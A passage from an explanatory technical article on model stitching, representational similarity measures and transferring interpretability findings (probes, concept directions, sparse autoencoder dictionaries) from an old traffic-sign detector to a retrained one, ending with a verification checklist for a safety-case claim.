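| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66.4% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 92.5% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96.1% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 19.2% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity then trained a separate classifier for each layer to recognize abnormal features. In most cases, the classifier could completely separate the features produced by task-trained stitches from those the back network normally computes, even though the stitched networks were accurate.

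The strongest evidence against using stitching to measure shared information comes from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognize the background colour and ignore the digit. They then trained stitches on images where each digit always had the same colour. At every cut, the colour network's early layers stitched to the digit network's late layers achieved higher accuracy than the digit network alone.

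The colour network's features could still contain traces of the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used images of plain colour, with no digit, and stitched a colour network to one that had learned only from grey digits. The stitched network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the front network with random numbers. For each class, they drew one random vector and added noise to make many examples. They then stitched these vectors into an ImageNet classifier that normally reaches 76% accuracy. Accuracy was about 5% when the vectors were stitched in before the first block of layers, but 97% before the third and 100% from the fourth on. They think stitching succeeded mainly because the classes formed separate clusters, which a stitch can map onto the back network's clusters regardless of what the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when they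 added enough noise to blur the clusters.

Unlike ordinary stitching, the plain-colour and random-number tests change the back network's task. The first colour test doesn't have this weakness, and it closely resembles the problem with traffic signs. If every stop sign in the images used to train the stitch stands on a pole, a front network that responds only to poles could work well when stitched to a back network that relies on the sign.

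In practice, replacing those layers still lowers accuracy by only 3 points on images like the test images. But this small drop doesn't imply that the two networks recognize objects in the same way.

### Controls for misleading stitches

Researchers have proposed several controls, which rule out different problems.

Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained front network to a trained back network. The penalty was high at later layers, so a 1×1 stitch can't build useful features there from an untrained network's output. It was low at early layers, so a successful stitch near the input is weak evidence of what training has produced. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a random network, to measure how much the stitch learns. This control doesn't address the colour experiment, where the front network had useful features of the wrong kind.

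Two networks agree much more closely if a stitch between them works by only reordering channels than if the stitch needs an arbitrary linear map. Csiszárik and colleagues found that, in later layers, rotations did as well as any other directly matched linear map. When they forced 80% to 90% of the stitch's weights to zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply. They conclude that the relationship between two networks' features is usually more complex than a pairing of channels.

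Direct matching fits the stitch without labels, so training can't push it toward abnormal features that raise accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity also tested direct matching much as Ding and colleagues had tested other measures, varying the seed and layer or deleting weak components. Its rank correlations with differences in accuracy were between 0.86 and 0.98 in all twelve tests, more consistent than those of CKA, PWCCA or Procrustes distance. But pole features still predict sign features if the shortcut is present in the images used for matching.

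Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this last problem by changing the training images:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the front network gives almost the same features at the cut as it does for the original.
2. Run this synthetic image through the complete back network and record its response.
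3. Train the stitch so that the combined network gives the same response to the synthetic image.
4. Test the combination on ordinary images.

If the front network responds only to poles, the synthetic image may contain a pole but no sign. A back network that relies on the sign would not detect one, so the stitch can't learn to translate "pole" into "stop sign". Using the original label in step 3 would let the stitch learn that translation, because the front network gives nearly the same features for the original and synthetic images.

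Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of one added pixel indicated the class. On ordinary images, this network did little better than chance. Yet its later layers stitched well into a normal network under every standard method, including direct matching. With the synthetic images, agreement between the stitched network and the normal one fell to chance, but it stayed higher when a normal network with a different seed replaced the pixel-trained one.

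The method may be too strict, since the synthetic images can look unlike anything either network has seen. Two networks that respond to every real photograph in the same way as each other could still respond differently to the synthetic images. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check the result against.

### Stitching detectors

These experiments used classifiers and face-recognition networks, and Athanasiadis and colleagues leave other vision tasks to future work. The closest result for detectors comes from Cao and colleagues, who placed one detector's backbone and neck under another's head. But they retrained the whole head, and Bansal and colleagues found that a test that retrains everything after the cut can fail to distinguish a trained front network from a random one.

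Stitching two copies of YOLOv3 would take more than one joining layer at most cuts. The neck takes input from layers 36 and 61 as well as from the end of the backbone, so placing one detector's backbone under another's neck requires three stitches. A cut before layer 36 needs only one, but shared ImageNet weights and generic early features make success likely there anyway. Class and box errors should be measured separately, because a stitch might preserve one kind of prediction better than the other.

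### What stitching and similarity indices each reveal

A stitching penalty is measured in units an engineer can interpret, such as points of accuracy, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9 has no such meaning. The penalty can also differ by direction, which can show that B's late layers work with A's features even if A's late layers don't work with B's features. This difference doesn't reliably show which features are better. Smith and colleagues found pairs where stitching raised accuracy in both directions, and even stitching a network to itself could raise it.

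A stitch can also give zero weight to features that the task doesn't need, but those features can still lower CKA. If a layer has 100 independent features of equal variance, adding 1,000 random ones of the same variance lowers its CKA with the original layer to 0.30. If positions are scrambled the same way for every image, a 1×1 stitch can't undo the scrambling, but CKA on flattened features doesn't change.

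An index requires no training and gives the same score every time. Klabunde and colleagues point out that randomness in training the stitch makes its results less stable. A high penalty is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a good stitch. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck from a random start but worked consistently well from the direct match. A failure from the direct match is therefore better evidence that the features are incompatible.

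Indices can also reflect differences that don't affect the task. If one detector represents nearby and distant cars as separate groups and another mixes them, both may still find every car in the test images. The stitching penalty could then be close to zero, while an index that compares distances between images would show the difference in grouping.

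## Carrying an interpretation from one network to another

Stitching passes one network's features to another through a small linear map. The same kind of map can carry an interpretation, such as "this combination of channels detects poles", from an old detector to its retrained successor. Whether a map is enough depends on what the interpretation describes.

| What it describes | Example from a traffic-sign detector | What it takes to carry it over |
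|---|---|---|
| A channel number | Channel 217 responds to poles | The same channel in the same place |
| A direction | A certain weighted sum of 512 channels is high where there is a pole | A map between the two feature spaces |
| A set of concepts | The layer separates signs, poles and road markings | A counterpart for every concept, and a search for new ones |
| A mechanism | The detector finds stop signs by the sign, not the pole | The same causes and effects in the new network |

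### Channels with a counterpart

If the manufacturer retrains the detector from a new seed, a label on channel 217 no longer applies, because the seed determines the order of the channels. If the manufacturer instead continues training from the old weights, channel 217 may keep its role. An engineer can check by correlating the channel's values on the same images before and after retraining.

Some channels do have counterparts elsewhere in the new network. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searches for them across eight vision models, including ResNets, vision transformers and three generators (networks that produce images). A generator makes 1,600 images, and the other networks process them. The search then correlates every generator channel with every channel of another network, over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each channel is among the other's five best matches. Channels from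 several networks that match the same generator channel count as one shared unit.

Grouping similar units typically left about 50 concepts, such as contours, shading, hands and shirts. But mutual matches are not necessarily close, since two channels can be each other's best match with a correlation of only 0.3.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the search produces matches by chance, and found hardly any in untrained networks. In trained vision transformers with 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%.

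The matched neurons also became more selective in larger networks. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features have their own neurons, which makes them easy to match, while the rest are mixed differently in each network. If so, matched channels would be a good place to start interpreting a new detector, but they would leave out the mixed features. The study covered only transformers, so the exponents may differ for convolutional detectors.

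### Moving a direction

A direction can be carried from one network to another without matching their channels. Suppose the old network produces the features x and the new one produces y = Ax, where A = diag(1/3, 3) divides the first feature by 3 and triples the second. These are networks X and Y from the four-image example, which have a perfect CCA score and a linear CKA of 0.22.

Suppose also that a probe with weights (1, 1) detects a concept in the old network, so x₁ + x₂ is high when the concept is present. Since x₁ = 3y₁ and x₂ = y₂/3, this sum equals 3y₁ + y₂/3, and the probe's weights in the new network must be (3, 1/3). Image 2 has the features (3, −1) in the old network and (1, −3) in the new one, and each network's probe gives 2. The old weights would give −2 in the new network, so the concept would seem to be absent.

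Suppose that adding the concept to an image moves the old network's features in the direction (1, 1). The same change moves the new network's features in the direction A(1, 1) = (1/3, 3). The directions for reading and adding the concept were the same in the old network, but in the new one the cosine between them is 2/9.11 = 0.22. (This equals the CKA only because of the numbers in this example.) In general, a probe v becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀv, while a direction s that adds the concept becomes As. For a rotation, (A⁻¹)ᵀ = A, so the two directions stay equal.

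Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that even a single network needs two directions per concept. The reading direction shows where in an image the concept is present, and the adding direction shows how the prediction responds when there is more of it. They give a standard formula for estimating the adding direction from the probe's output z:

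s = cov(x, z)/var(z)

For the probe (1, 1) on the four images, the formula gives (0.9, 0.1) in the old network, because the images vary mostly along the first feature. In the new network it gives (0.3, 0.3), which equals A(0.9, 0.1). An engineer therefore needs to move only the probe and can then estimate the adding direction from the new detector's activations. The formula assumes that everything else in the features varies independently of the concept, which is not true of street images in which every stop sign stands on a pole.

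The distinction also affects TCAV, because its concept vector is a probe but is used to predict the effect of adding the concept. Suppose the gradient of the class score in the old network is (1, −2). Its product with the concept vector (1, 1) is −1, so adding more of the concept lowers the score. If the new network computes the same function, its gradient is (3, −2/3), and the product with the moved probe (3, 1/3) is 8.8. TCAV would now wrongly indicate that adding more of the concept raises the score. The product with the correct adding direction, (1/3, 3), is still −1. FastCAV avoids this problem because it uses a difference between averages, which moves in the same way as an adding direction.

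With a perfect CCA score, a direction can therefore be moved to the other network only through a fitted linear map, and the rule for probes differs from the rule for directions added to activations. A perfect linear CKA score means that the centred features differ only by a rotation and an overall scaling. The same rotation then works for both kinds of direction, but the engineer still has to find it. A perfect score on either measure does not justify reusing the old coordinates. X and Z have a CKA of 1, yet a probe with weights (1, 0) reads a different feature in Z because the two features are swapped.

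A perfect score shows only that the map fits the images used in the comparison. With 200 images and 512 channels, many maps fit every image exactly but give different results on new images. The engineer needs more images than channels to fit the map, and additional images to test it.

Real layers never match exactly and may differ in width, so A may have no inverse. The engineer can instead fit a map between the two sets of features, without concept labels. To move a probe v, the engineer fits a map from the new features to the old, x ≈ By, and uses Bᵀv as the new probe. To move an adding direction, the map has to go from the old features to the new.

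### Connecting features to words

An engineer can map every detector into one space where words already have positions, instead of moving each direction from detector to detector. CLIP provides such a space. Its image network and text network were trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar vectors.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted a linear map plus a constant from the features of ordinary vision networks to CLIP's image features, minimizing squared error on ImageNet photographs without using labels. They could then turn a phrase such as "in a tree" into a CLIP vector and measure how closely each image's mapped features pointed in that direction.

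The maps often explained more than 60% of the variance in the target network's features, and about a fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough to fit one. Using only the category names, vision transformers trained without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. But most networks recognized digits only slightly better than chance, and CLIP itself did poorly. The method would therefore be a poor way to find out how a detector distinguishes a 30 speed limit sign from an 80 sign.

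Moayeri and colleagues also built a classifier whose only input is how well an image matches each of 28 attributes, such as colours and object parts. It sorted images into ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a classifier given the true attributes. The attribute scores were less accurate, with an image that had an attribute scoring higher than one without it about 80% of the time. The scores may therefore carry information about the class beyond the attributes they are named after, so the classifier's high accuracy does not show that each name is right.

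The attributes still helped explain errors. The classifier mistook one truck for a ship, and the attribute that contributed most to the "ship" prediction was "blue", probably because of the sky. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe the features behind a classifier's prediction, choosing from descriptions proposed with the help of language and vision-language models.

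The map's accuracy also depends on its training objective. When Moayeri and colleagues trained it to classify ImageNet photographs instead of reproducing CLIP's features, accuracy rose by about 5 points on tasks similar to ImageNet but fell by about 11 on unrelated tasks. Stitches trained on the task loss have a similar weakness. Maps also worked less well from a space with fewer dimensions to one with more, which could be a problem for a detector's narrower layers.

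When a detector is retrained, "pole" keeps the same CLIP vector, so only the map needs to be refitted. But the map can confuse poles with signs for the same reason a stitch can.

### Comparing sets of concepts

A direct way to find out whether a new network has an old concept is to predict the concept from the new features. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, do this in four steps:

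1. Cut images of one class into patches and run the patches through both networks.
2. Factor one network's features into ten concepts, much as ICE does, to get the amount of each concept in each patch.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these amounts from the other network's features, with a penalty that favours using few of them.
4. On new images, correlate the predicted amounts with the actual ones.

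They then swap the networks and repeat, because each network may have concepts that the other lacks.

A test of the method used two ResNet-18 networks trained on photographs of birds, some with an added pink square. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of the common eider, a duck, so it helped identify the species. For the second, it appeared on half of all images and gave no information about the species. The first network developed a concept for the square that the second network's features could not predict, with a similarity of about 0. Two other eider concepts, for the plumage and the water behind the bird, matched closely between the networks.

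The traffic-sign detector needs almost the same test for poles, although the pink square was easier to isolate because many patches of the same photograph did not contain it.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested whether a mismatch affects the network's output. They replaced the actual amounts of one concept with the predicted ones, rebuilt the features, and ran the rest of the network. Poor predictions changed the output when the concept was important but had little effect otherwise. An engineer could use this test to decide which mismatches are worth investigating.

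The concepts were fairly stable across seeds. Average similarity was 0.89 between two networks that started from the same pre-trained weights and trained on birds with different seeds, and 0.80 between networks that started from two different kinds of pre-training. In separate experiments with ResNet-18, leaving waterbirds out of the training images had only a small effect. Adding photographs of cars made many more concepts dissimilar, and each network became worse at predicting the other's concepts. Retraining a detector with a new class of object could therefore change its old concepts too.

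Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can share the images that activate them most and be uncorrelated on the rest, so comparing those images is not enough. They also show the patches where the prediction gives the largest overestimates and underestimates. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for images of weight plates and too low for images of people, so the transformer seemed to lack that specific concept.

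### One dictionary for several networks

ICE and ordinary sparse autoencoders find concepts in one network at a time, so the concepts have to be matched across networks afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) train one autoencoder on several networks together. Each network has its own encoder and directions, but all share the same list of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen network turns that network's features into a few active concepts, and the autoencoder has to rebuild every network's features from those concepts. If concept 40 stood for dog faces in one network and bolts in another, the reconstruction would fail.

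They applied this to three vision transformers trained in different ways: DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary classifier. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three. Equal frequency is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because a concept that is active on 100 patches in each network gets a perfect score even if those patches are completely different from one network to the next.

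A stricter measure is the share of a concept's activity in one network that coincides with activity in both of the others. This share was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the classifier and 34% for SigLIP. For the 100 or so most important concepts, it was 50% to 80%. Some concepts were active only in DINOv2, including several for perspective lines and tilted views.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that such a method shares only the numbering of the concepts, since each network keeps its own directions. Their autoencoder projects all features to the same number of dimensions, then rebuilds them from one set of shared directions plus a private set for each network. The shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance. One network's features explained only 20% of the variance in another's with the universal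 autoencoder, and 41% with a related method, SPARC.

These figures measure different things. The 54% comes from encoding and rebuilding the same network's features, which is easier than predicting one network's features from another's. A search across networks is better evidence. Zhu and Luo used an image's shared features in one network to look for the same image among 50,000 in another. They found it up to a hundred times as often as with the unaligned features, although the success rate was still low.

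They also froze the shared directions and fitted a linear adapter to apply them to CLIP, which had played no part in training. The directions explained 48% to 50% of the variance. An engineer could keep the old dictionary for a retrained detector and fit only an adapter. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the result comes from the adapter. The main experiments used transformers, but other versions included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

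### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Dictionaries can also differ when they are trained on the same network. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders, each with 4,096 concepts, on the same SigLIP2 features and varied only the autoencoder's seed. After the best one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between two dictionaries was only 0.16.

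Most of those concepts were rarely active. The 512 most active ones accounted for about 99% of all activity, and their similarity was 0.92, so they are reliable enough to carry over, at least in this network. The less active concepts still matter for safety, because a concept for a rare traffic sign could easily be among the unstable ones.

The same problem occurs in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred when the autoencoder was trained with a different seed. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a feature space rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

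In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features contribute most to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but together they reflect structure that recurs. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another by (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The cosine between a direction from one dictionary and a direction from the other is never above 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. In such cases an engineer should carry over the plane, not the individual directions.

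This instability also affects how to interpret the universal autoencoder's results. Only 23% to 38% of its concepts had a cosine above 0.5 with a concept from an autoencoder trained on one of the networks alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Part of the mismatch may just be the difference between any two dictionaries, which one could measure by training the separate autoencoders twice.

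### Whether two networks share a mechanism

Two networks can have the same features and use them differently. Suppose the same layer in two detectors has one feature for poles and one for stop signs, with identical values in both. The old detector's head uses only the sign feature, and the new one's uses only the pole feature. CKA at this layer is 1, any probe trained on one detector's layer works unchanged on the other's, and the detectors agree on every image in which signs and poles appear together. But when a pole stands alone, only the new detector reports a stop sign.

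Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two networks solve a task with the same algorithm, without having to describe the algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. The test works as follows:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect how it performs the task.
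2. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to its sibling than to a variant of the second network. Distance here means how poorly a linear map turns one network's features into the other's. Repeat the check starting from the second network.
3. Do this for n rounds and count the s checks in which the sibling was closer. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an algorithm, the sibling should be closer in only about half the checks, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If the sibling is closer in 18 of the 20 checks in ten rounds, the score is 0.2.

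Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list, and two counted the numbers. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, but the average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out who receives the drink in a sentence such as "John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that the two families use different internal circuits for this. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why, so a high score for one pair does not prove that the two models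 share a mechanism.

Applying this to detectors would be difficult. Researchers would first have to identify which parts of the detector do not matter for the task, which is already much of the work of interpreting it. The score also depends on how much the variants differ. If the alterations are small, each variant will always be closest to another variant of the same detector, so two detectors will score 0 even if they share a mechanism. Intervening directly on the concept in question is more practical.

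### Checking a retrained detector

Suppose the safety case for the old traffic-sign detector claims that removing "pole" from its features barely affects how well it finds stop signs. The engineer could check whether this still holds for the new version as follows:

1. **Keep the evidence.** Before retraining, save the old network, the probe for "pole", the images and the measured effect of the removal. Train the probe several times to see how much it varies within one detector.
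2. **Choose the images.** Use full-size street images, including poles without signs and signs without poles. Have more images than channels and set some aside for testing. Keep frames from the same drive together so that near-copies do not end up on both sides of the split.
3. **Find the layer.** Start at the same relative depth as in the old detector and compare nearby layers using debiased CKA. Plot the principal components to make sure that a few unusual images don't decide the score.
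4. **Move the probe.** Fit a map from the new features to the old and use it to convert the probe. On the test images, correlate the converted probe's output with the old probe's output. Compare the result with the variation from step 1 and with a map fitted to shuffled images. If the correlation is no better than with shuffled images, the old probe is of no use, and the engineer has to look for the concept from scratch.
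5. **Check what the probe reads.** The old probe may have responded to the surroundings of poles, and a good map would carry that fault over. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring how well a concept vector marks the concept's pixels and how well it withstands changes to the image. Images of signs without poles are especially useful here.
6. **Intervene.** Estimate the adding direction in the new detector and remove "pole" from the features. Measure the change in class scores and boxes separately, and compare it with the effect of random directions of the same length. Then confirm the result on real or edited images with the pole missing, since a change to the features may produce values that no image would.
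7. **Look for new concepts.** Factor the new detector's features into concepts and try to predict them from the old detector's features. A concept that is important to the new detector but that the old features cannot predict needs its own interpretation, because no finding from the old detector covers it.

The intervention matters most for the claim in the safety case. If the share of stop signs found fell by 1 percentage point when "pole" was removed from the old detector but falls by 20 points when it is removed from the new one, the claim is no longer true, even if the probe carried over perfectly.
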